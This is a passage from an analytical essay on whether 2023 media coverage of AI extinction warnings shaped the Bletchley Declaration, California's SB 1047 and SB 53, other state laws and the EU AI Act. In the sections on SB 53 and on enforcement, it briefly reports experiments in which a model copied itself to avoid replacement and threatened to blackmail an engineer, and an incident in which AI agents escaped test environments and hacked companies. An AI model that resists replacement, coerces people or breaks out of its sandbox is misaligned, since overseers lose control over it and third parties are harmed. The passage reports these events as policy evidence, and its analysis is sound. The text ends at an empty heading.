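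| How they described the urgency | They affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing these issues | They called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and possible responses |
| What they agreed to do | Cooperate on the broad range of AI risks | Identify shared risks, build scientific evidence, develop national policies and support a research network |

The Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophe only once, recognising the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models. The signatories feared that people might misuse the models, or that the models might not act as people intended. These dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models making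 disinformation worse. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and some specialised ones, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This standard rises as models improve, like the capability standard later included in the EU's AI Act. But they set no compute threshold and did not need one, because they attached no legal duty to the definition.

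The present harms that governments listed at Bletchley were more numerous and more specific. They covered familiar subjects such as discrimination, data protection and human oversight, as well as manipulated and deceptive content. Governments therefore acknowledged the harms AI was already causing, but they set out a detailed agenda only for frontier AI.

The signatories resolved to work together on AI risks in general, strengthen cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of safety researchers, and maintain a global dialogue. They did not agree to stop any training runs, license models or pass laws, though they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They said that developers of powerful models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. Each country could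 classify risks and make policy according to its own laws and circumstances.

The government was more specific about testing on the second day. According to its *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral, recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China had joined the declaration the day before but was not among the countries in this session.

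The government also launched the AI Safety Institute (later renamed) to succeed the taskforce. The institute's staff would test advanced models and research their risks. They were not regulators and could not prevent a model's release or demand access to it, so they depended on companies to give access voluntarily.

### Why no law followed

The government still had its old reasons for avoiding legislation after its focus changed. In March it had argued that Britain could use its freedom outside the EU to attract AI companies, and that it needed stronger evidence before deciding on new laws. An institute that tested models would collect such evidence without imposing duties on anyone. The government had changed which risks it cared most about and how much effort it put into studying them, but it was still monitoring the technology before deciding whether to regulate it. In this respect it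 changed course less than the summit made it seem.

Legislation would also have needed more time and agreement than a summit or a taskforce. The MEPs who became concerned about foundation models in the spring could add an article to a law already under negotiation, but British ministers had no AI bill to amend. They would have had to decide what to require, consult companies and regulators, draft a bill and take it through Parliament. A summit required invitations and diplomacy, and ministers could fund a taskforce from the government's budget.

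Diplomacy also made the declaration less demanding. The British wanted the United States, China and the EU to agree to the same text, but their laws and interests differed widely, and every additional government had its own reasons to resist specific duties. The signatories broadly agreed about the problem but gave few details about what to do, and they explicitly accepted that their approaches might differ.

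### Crisis, framing and institutions

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) gives the most direct academic support for the view that fear changed British policy. The study, which focuses on the ideas behind policymaking, finds that the UK shifted its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The change in the government's announcements between April and June fits this account well.

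Cheung traces the crisis to the release of well-known generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023, which spread concern about existential threats. The finding supports the claim that the idea of an existential threat influenced policy, but it is weaker evidence that ministers got that idea from press coverage. They could also have got it from their own officials, who had written about existential risk in March, or from the company heads in May.

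*Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examines how officials defined the problem in the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the British summit. It compares them with the principles of Responsible Innovation, an approach in which the public helps decide what a technology should be for. Officials mostly discussed how to manage AI's risks and said little about its purpose. A few developed countries dominated the initiatives.

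In a summary of *Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane explains that the debate was largely about whether existential or immediate risks mattered more. Both sides saw managing risk as the main task. Ulnicane calls the result a "governance fix", by analogy with the "technological fix", in which engineers offer a quick technical solution to a complicated social problem. In a governance fix, experts would quickly write rules for a technology that the public used widely but had little say in governing.

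Sunak's personal interests are unlikely to fully explain this framing, because it appeared in three initiatives with different organisers. A shared cause, such as ChatGPT or the worldwide warnings, is more plausible. But officials had discussed AI in terms of risk well before 2023, as in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The extinction debate may have changed which risks governments discussed, rather than led them to treat AI policy as risk management in the first place.

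Busch's *Between Regulation and Promotion* compares how Britain and Germany, which have similar levels of economic development but very different political institutions, balanced regulating generative AI against promoting it. After setting out the timeline of decisions in each country, it concludes that governments relied less on rational evaluation of their goals than on past experience of regulation and the opportunities their political systems offered. It also finds that the perception of enormous time pressure contributed considerably to how they decided.

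This helps explain how such different policies could follow the same warnings. Britain and Germany both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. That month Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding duties for the makers of foundation models, because the EU was about to adopt some. Britain had left the EU and had no such proposal to argue over. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show exactly how much institutions mattered. Still, Busch's account leaves a plausible role for coverage, which could have added to the time pressure without deciding what either government did.

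### Ambition, advisers and company access

Sunak's wish for an international role is a good explanation for the choice of a summit. His ministers had already written in the white paper that Britain should lead the international conversation on AI governance, so the ambition did not come from the spring's warnings. In June they promoted the summit as the first of its kind and, in the same announcement, welcomed AI companies' expansion in Britain. In September the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, presented the summit to the UN General Assembly, according to UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. That month the government told Parliament that Britain was already "a world-leader" in safe AI innovation, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

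The case that coverage affected British policy is strongest for the summit's focus on frontier risks, which ambition alone does not explain. Britain could have invited the same governments to discuss AI in medicine, the future of work or the economic growth that ministers had emphasised in April. The warnings gave Sunak a subject that other leaders already recognised as serious. Without them, he might still have held an international meeting on AI in late 2023, but he would have had less reason to devote it to the most dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models.

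The influence of advisers is clearer in the taskforce's creation than in its turn to safety. The AI Council had asked for national capability, which is what ministers first promised. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was advising on the taskforce by April, when its stated aims were still mostly economic. Someone inside the government had evidently thought about existential risk and compute monitoring before the white paper came out, but they were not yet a priority. Because some officials already understood the subject, the government would have found it easier to respond to the warnings.

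The companies' direct access to Sunak is a stronger alternative explanation to the coverage. He heard about the risks from the people building the models, and their joint statement with him mentioned existential threats before the extinction statement made headlines. The companies also controlled the access to models that the taskforce needed. Voluntary testing suited them better than a law, but it equally suited the government, which had already rejected early legislation. If the company heads would have met Sunak and raised the same concerns without any public alarm, the coverage added little to what he learned. But the alarm of April and May may have been why he wanted to see them, or why they expected him to listen.

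Twelve MEPs had already called for a summit on 17 April, about seven weeks before Sunak announced his, but summits are such a common diplomatic response that this is weak evidence that he took the idea from them. If he did, the pause letter might have influenced him indirectly, because the MEPs had cited it.

### The critics outside the summit

Critics objected to the summit's subject and its guest list. On 30 October, two days before it opened, civil society groups published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity" dominated by big technology companies. They complained that it would marginalise the workers most affected by AI. Trade unions also criticised the government for leaving workers out.

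The letter got a good deal of attention. The organisers' list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for the week from 30 October to 6 November, including the Financial Times, the Guardian and the BBC's evening television news. The list counts mentions of the letter and its organisers without showing how prominent they were in each report, but it does show that critics of the focus on frontier AI could attract press coverage of their own.

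Academic critics made a related complaint. *Frontier AI power and the public interest* (European University Institute) argued that dangerous capabilities and testing before release had taken up much of the attention at the summit, and that the more basic questions were who controlled the technology and who set the agenda for it. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) contrasted the headlines about extinction with more ordinary harms, such as damage to journalism and the replacement of human contact by machines that imitate it. It also warned that governments could use vague appeals to the "public interest" to justify what they already wanted to do.

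These critics had a strong case about participation, since the companies took part in the session on testing while many groups that spoke for workers and citizens were left outside. Their case against the declaration's text was weaker, because it included a whole paragraph on present harms. The open letter probably wasn't the reason for that paragraph, since it came out only two days before the governments agreed to the declaration, which left very little time to renegotiate a text among 28 countries and the EU. Earlier criticism or the other governments' priorities are more likely explanations.

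## What happened after coverage fell: the state bills of 2024 and the fate of the 2023 provisions

Public searches about extinction from AI had fallen back by the end of 2023, within weeks of the Bletchley summit. Many politicians remained interested in catastrophic risks, which suggests that coverage alone had not put those risks into laws and policies. The California legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in August 2024, and after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, three states enacted milder laws that reused many of its parts. The EU began to enforce its rules for the most capable models in 2026. The American executive order, however, ended on the day a new president took office. The number of companies that had to comply and the ease with which a later government could cancel the measure explain this record better than the amount of coverage does.

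The period is an imperfect test of the coverage's influence. Interest in extinction faded, but news about the dangers of AI in general kept growing. AI models also became much more capable after 2023, which gave legislators new reasons to worry. A provision that outlived the spike evidently did not need constant alarm to survive, but the alarm of 2023 may still have had nothing to do with its creation.

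### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first proposed rules for the largest AI models in September 2023, in SB 294. It was an intent bill, which California legislators use to invite comments before they write the full text. Wiener wanted developers to test their most advanced models for dangers, tell the state how they would respond to warning signs, and pay for harm they should have foreseen. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. The rules would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which Wiener had not yet specified.

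Senator Scott Wiener's reasons were mostly about the technology. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, discusses ChatGPT, the misuse of biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and the rapid growth of computing, and includes one sentence on the warnings from AI's creators. Like Biden, Wiener also regretted that society had adopted social media before weighing the risks. He had consulted specialists, including Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

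Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and by then he relied more on the warnings. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office pointed to repeated warnings from the three most cited researchers in machine learning, quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill, and recommended an article about Hinton's departure from Google. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help develop and promote it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had published the extinction statement.

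*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's official staff analysis from April, quotes both the pause letter and the extinction statement. It says the bill was meant to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms". Documents link neither the AI Act nor Biden's order to the warnings as clearly.

However, the warnings probably influenced the bill more through the people behind them than through the press. Some of the researchers and organisations that issued the warnings campaigned for the bill, and they could have done so without any coverage. Californian legislators had also endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018. These principles came out of a Future of Life Institute conference and recognise that the risks of AI may be catastrophic or existential. The resolution endorsing them imposed no duties, so it shows that the legislature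 knew of the danger but not that it would have acted. The coverage probably helped by making Hinton, Bengio and a one-sentence statement authorities that committee staff could cite. Without it, Wiener might still have written a bill on AI, since ChatGPT had impressed him, but he would have been less likely to limit it to catastrophic harm.

The bill's details had other sources. The committee's staff noted that Wiener had used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and he also used the order's figure for large computing clusters. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, he described the bill as putting into law what the largest companies had already voluntarily promised to do. He justified the threshold by saying that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations. Tests of those models had shown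 warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he wanted compulsory testing to start with the next generation.

Legislators changed SB 1047 considerably between March and August. The final text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Subject | Version of March 2024 | Version passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million |
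| Before training | Certify, under penalty of perjury, that the model would have no hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Adopt safeguards and a written safety plan |
| Training a model despite an unreasonable risk | Ban on starting | No ban on starting |
| Releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk | Ban | Ban |
| Audits | "As appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

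Legislators removed the ban on starting to train a dangerous model, which was the provision closest to the pause letter. Some of the amendments came from Anthropic, according to *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024). But legislators also strengthened the bill by making outside audits compulsory.

The new cost test would have loosened the bill as computing became cheaper. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, $100 million buys a training run of 10^26 operations. If the price of computing fell by half, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold would double. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the fixed sum as a reassurance to smaller companies, because only the legislature could change it.

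Both chambers passed the bill at the end of August, fifteen months after the extinction statement, by roughly three votes to one. These majorities are good evidence that legislators would still vote for rules on catastrophic risk after public interest in extinction had dropped. But the bill itself had become a public controversy by then, so legislators were still acting under public attention.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computation. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He also thought that legislators should consider how people used a model,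 such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The European Commission had started from much the same view in 2021.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made the argument about small models in April. Newsom may have taken it from the industry, or he may have chosen a respectable argument to justify a decision he made for other reasons. He did not dismiss the danger when he rejected the bill, as he might have if concern about it had simply faded.

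### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's legislators passed a very different AI law in the spring of 2024. SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, health care, education or housing, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains. Companies that developed or used such systems would have had to carry out yearly impact assessments and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

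The warnings about catastrophe had little, if any, influence on Colorado's AI Act. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), its drafters modelled it on the EU's risk levels, which predate the pause letter. It addressed the harms that critics of the extinction debate feared politicians would neglect. ChatGPT itself may have made legislators more willing to regulate all kinds of AI, but that would not be an effect of the warnings.

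Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). He warned that compliance would be complicated for companies and that differing state laws could hamper innovation. Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, so the 2024 law never took effect.

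Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but still requires transparency and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

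Colorado's experience makes it harder to blame fading coverage for the setbacks to other AI laws. Coverage of extinction risk did not prompt Colorado's law, so the decline in that coverage can hardly explain why legislators gave the law up. Polis complained about the burden on business.

### What three states kept from SB 1047

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the most advanced models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener used their recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

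SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first offence, and 30% after that.

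Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by computation, yet he later signed a law with the same computing threshold. The new law's duties were much lighter, and its revenue test exempted smaller companies from most of them. This suggests that he cared at least as much about the burden on developers as about how the law selected models.

The arguments for the law had changed too. In 2024, Senate staff reprinted much of the pause letter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the extinction statement one sentence, after several pages of newer evidence. Committee staff described an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its code to the computer meant for its successor, and another in which a model threatened to blackmail an engineer. They also relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio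 led and which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The alarm of 2023 may therefore have influenced SB 53 indirectly, through the research that governments commissioned at the time. But the experiments gave legislators reasons for concern that did not depend on the 2023 warnings.

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The final version of March 2026 closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

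Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* compares it with the two earlier laws.

| Idea in SB 1047 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
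| Published safety plan | Kept | Kept | Kept, from 2028 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Yearly independent audits | None | None | Kept, from 2028 |
| A new state body to write rules | None; a department recommends changes | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None; an existing agency handles reports |

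The audit requirement is the most striking provision to survive. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained it, in 2024, and Californian legislators cut a later version, due to start in 2030, from SB 53. Illinois then adopted the requirement in SB 315, three years after the burst of AI risk coverage. But neither SB 53 nor SB 315 includes SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model or its requirement that developers be able to shut one down. The states kept the duties to plan, publish and report, and left most decisions about the models to the companies.

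The 10^26 computing threshold has outlasted the federal order that made it official. The same threshold also covers more models as they use more computation. In early 2024 it covered only future models. The SB 53 analysis cites a projection that some 2026 models would use about a hundred times as much computation as 2023 models. If the 2023 models used 10^25 operations, the 2026 models would use 10^27, ten times the threshold.

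The three laws could still be overturned, because on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York finished its law and Illinois passed one despite the order. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country.

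### The order, the British institute and the AI Act

Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, and the duty to report large training runs to the federal government lost its legal basis. In February 2024, Wiener's office had already called the order's future doubtful and given that as a reason for California to pass its own law. Baumgartner and Jones describe this kind of move from one American institution to another.

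The British AI Safety Institute survived, but in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. Research on cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the main concerns at Bletchley, remained central to the institute's work, though the new name suggested a retreat from the language of 2023.

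The EU's rules on general-purpose models have lasted best. On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part in drafting it. More than twenty companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Uuk. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

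The legal duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Since then, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on sale before August 2025 comply.

By contrast, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. An amending law moved the start date for most of them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

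The AI Act's duties for the most capable models, which entered the negotiations in 2023, began on time, while its high-risk rules, which predate the spike in coverage, were delayed. This is the reverse of what one would expect if the Act's strictness had followed the coverage. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were late. Another is that those rules affect employers, banks, hospitals and their suppliers across Europe, while the duties for the most capable models affect a small number of developers.

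### Whether shocks produce lasting policy

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that politicians who act during a burst of attention create institutions that outlast it. The measures discussed here only partly support this prediction.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it takes to undo it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Biden's order | A few developers and owners of large clusters | A president's signature | Revoked |
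| British institute | Nobody | A decision by ministers | Renamed |
| EU rules for the most capable models | A few developers | A new EU law | Enforceable |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Companies in many industries | A new EU law | Postponed |
| Colorado's law of 2024 | Companies in many industries | A new state law | Replaced before it started |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers | A new state law or a successful federal challenge | In force |

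Among the measures that only a vote could undo, those that applied to a few rich companies lasted, while those that applied to many ordinary ones were weakened. Six cases cannot prove a rule, and there are other explanations. For instance, Anthropic supported SB 53, so opposition to it was less united than opposition to Colorado's law. But the pattern fits the theory's idea that friction makes policies hard to change, since only a broad group of unhappy businesses overcame it.

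The EU also fits the prediction that new specialists take over a subject once politicians move on. According to Uuk, the Commission's AI Office employs more than 125 people, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can alert it to new dangers. The office's staff have a professional reason to keep working on catastrophic risks regardless of press coverage.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is much more doubtful about relying on shocks. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he addresses campaigners who admit that their proposals are politically impossible now but expect a dramatic event to change that. He thinks such an event may never come in a useful form. Safeguards may prevent small disasters until a large one happens, near misses rarely make national news, and jobs may disappear too gradually to cause a sudden outcry. If criminals used AI in a cyberattack or to make a pathogen, investigators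 might not discover this until public attention had moved on.

He also fears that a shock would lead to the wrong policy. A scandal over faked videos, for example, would bring in experts on faked videos and leave out those who worry about more powerful systems. He expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians take positions and pass laws that later events do not easily change. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built in response to a real threat but designed for the previous war, which German forces went around in 1940.

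Events since 2023 partly contradict him on near misses. The experiments in the SB 53 analysis harmed nobody, but committee staff used them to justify a law. Near misses may do little to excite the public but still persuade specialists who are already looking for evidence. This would help explain how rules on catastrophic risk spread between states without another wave of alarm like the one in 2023.

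His worry about outdated defences is harder to dismiss. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. By October the AI Office was investigating, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of the rules. Officials could respond within months because the EU already had a law and an office to enforce it. But the agents had escaped from test environments, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the rules negotiated in 2023 cover models on the market but leave a gap for models still in the laboratory.

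California's legislators may have left a similar gap. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 limits several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A developer whose agent broke into another company's computers might not have to report it unless someone was hurt or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. However, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

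In early December the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions. It could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

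## Do the texts contain what the letters asked for?

Several rules that outlasted the coverage, such as outside audits and duties tied to computing power, resemble measures the Future of Life Institute requested in spring 2023. Officials adopted parts of the institute's list, but not the pause that made its letter famous, and every request they met in full predated the letter. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the coverage put these measures into law, and several other explanations fit at least as well.

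### The requests

The Future of Life Institute opened its letter with the pause and put its other policy requests near the end. It asked for new AI regulators, tracking of powerful models and large pools of computing power, and watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic. It also asked for audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption AI might cause. Newspaper readers could easily have missed these requests. Fortune put the six-month ban in its headline and reported the other requests further down.

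Two weeks after the public debate began, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) expanded the list into seven recommendations. A company would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power, and cloud companies would check who their customers were. Independent auditors would have to certify general-purpose models before release, and the makers would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The institute also wanted hidden watermarks inside the models, because someone had leaked Meta's LLaMA model in March.

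The institute wrote that these ideas "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts", and its footnotes support this. It took its plan for national agencies from a December 2021 article by the economist Anton Korinek. For monitoring computing power, it cited a submission to a British government review in August 2022 by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic. It also cited Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, who had just proposed a technical system for limiting how and when companies train models.

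The extinction statement proposed no measures, so it cannot be compared with the laws in this way. The Center for AI Safety wanted it to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Any effect it had was on how much priority officials gave the subject.

### Which requests officials met

In the table, "yes" means a text contains substantially the same measure as the request, and "partly" means it contains a weaker or narrower one. The last five requests come from the April paper.

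| Request | Earlier proposal | AI Act | US order | Bletchley Declaration | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of at least six months | Only a vague suggestion by OpenAI, February 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| New regulator for AI | Korinek, 2021 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking of powerful models and computing clusters | Whittlestone and colleagues, 2022 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content | EU draft, 2021 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
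| Outside audits | EU draft, 2021, for some high-risk AI | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Liability for harm | European Commission, September 2022 | No | No | No | Partly |
| Public money for safety research | American task force, January 2023, for AI research in general | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Institutions for economic and political disruption | None that the institute cited | No | No | No | No |
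| Risk assessment before access to large computing power | Shavit, March 2023, in a related form | No | No | No | Partly |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Trump's order of January 2021 | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Duty to record or report safety incidents | EU draft, 2021 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Watermarks inside models, to trace leaks | Technical research, 2021 | No | No | No | No |
| Telling people that they are talking to a machine | California law, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No |

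Of the 52 comparisons, nine are full matches and eleven are partial. The full matches involve seven requests, and someone had proposed each one before the letter came out.

Some of the partial matches are weak. Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required officials to study watermarking and write guidance on it, but they had to plan labels only for the government's own content. The order's provision on audits also called for guidance and benchmarks. At Bletchley, the UK government and its guests agreed to support a network of safety researchers but promised it no money. The AI Act requires makers to notify the Commission of their largest models, but it has no register of computing clusters. It requires outside checks for some high-risk AI but not for general-purpose models.

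The California Legislature came closest to the institute's rule on access to computing power. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. But the developer would have written the plan itself, and no official would have had to approve it before training started. The liability provision also fell short of the institute's request. The state could have sued a developer that broke the law and caused harm, but developers would not have been strictly liable.

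### What a match can show

Regulators, audits and incident reports are common ways to control dangerous products. The institute itself cited government oversight of new medicines as a precedent. An official who had never heard of the letter would probably have included some of these measures in an AI law.

A shared source can easily look like influence. For example, the institute's April paper recommended that agencies oversee models that exceeded a certain amount of computation or affected a particularly large group of people. EU negotiators later used both computation and reach to identify models with systemic risk. But the institute had taken the idea from Korinek's 2021 article, and the negotiators had a precedent for the reach test in their own Digital Markets Act.

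Unusual details would be better evidence, and the institute asked for several. It wanted chips with built-in software that would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, a guarantee that AI systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and at least a quarter of any new national AI laboratory's resources for safety research. None of the four texts contains any of these details.

Invented percentages can show why such details matter. Suppose officials influenced by the letter had a 60% chance of including outside audits, and officials who ignored it had a 50% chance. Finding audits in a law would multiply the odds that the letter influenced it by only 1.2. If the chances of including chips that alert regulators were 5% and 0.1%, finding that measure would multiply the odds by 50.

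The pause got the headlines, but no government adopted it, while officials adopted several measures that reporters mentioned in passing or not at all. This counts against the simplest theory of media influence, in which officials adopt whatever the press covers most. However, the pause was also by far the most demanding request, so coverage might have raised its chances, but not enough for it to be adopted.

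The demand for a pause could also have helped the milder requests by making them look moderate. Twelve members of the European Parliament rejected the letter's alarmism in their reply but accepted the need to act, which fits this idea. They might have taken the same position without the letter, because most of them had been negotiating an AI law for months. Comparing requests with laws cannot show whether the pause demand had this effect, because the effect would not be visible in the laws' wording.

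The campaigners themselves claimed only modest results. On the day of the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". That September, the institute wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had started a global conversation and that the EU had since strengthened its draft law. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, wrote in the same article that there had been a lot of talk and that "no new laws have passed".

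In *The Pause Letter*, written a year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, welcomed Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act. He had an incentive to claim credit, but he did not attribute any particular provision to the letter. He also wrote that companies still faced little or no legal liability when people misused their systems to harm others.

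### The same coverage in different places

Politicians in Brussels, Washington, London and Sacramento could all read the same warnings, but they produced very different texts. Shared coverage cannot by itself explain the differences. Each government's existing legal tools and plans explain them better. The EU had a bill to amend, Biden had a law that let him demand information, and British ministers had a taskforce and a policy against early legislation. California's legislators could write a new bill, so they could include audits and penalties.

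Coverage could more easily explain what the texts have in common. In all four, officials singled out the most capable models and expected someone to test them or report on tests. The pause letter had focused on the same models, but so had the specialists who advised these governments, and the release of GPT-4 gave officials a separate reason to pay attention to such models.

The four texts are also not independent tests. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that SB 1047 drew on concepts from Biden's order. If coverage influenced the order and Wiener then borrowed from the order, the two texts would reflect a single effect of the coverage.

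Colorado's legislators followed the same national news as California's. Foley & Lardner (2024) describe California's SB 1047 as following in the footsteps of Colorado's law, but Colorado's law dealt with discrimination and SB 1047 with catastrophe. The coverage may have made both legislatures keener to regulate AI, but it did not determine which harms they chose to address.

China accepted the Bletchley declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm, although its government controls the press and has little need to respond to headlines. This suggests that a government could recognise the danger without pressure from alarming press coverage. The evidence is weak, though, because the declaration imposed no duties and China gained a place in the discussion while giving up almost nothing.

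### New products and older proposals

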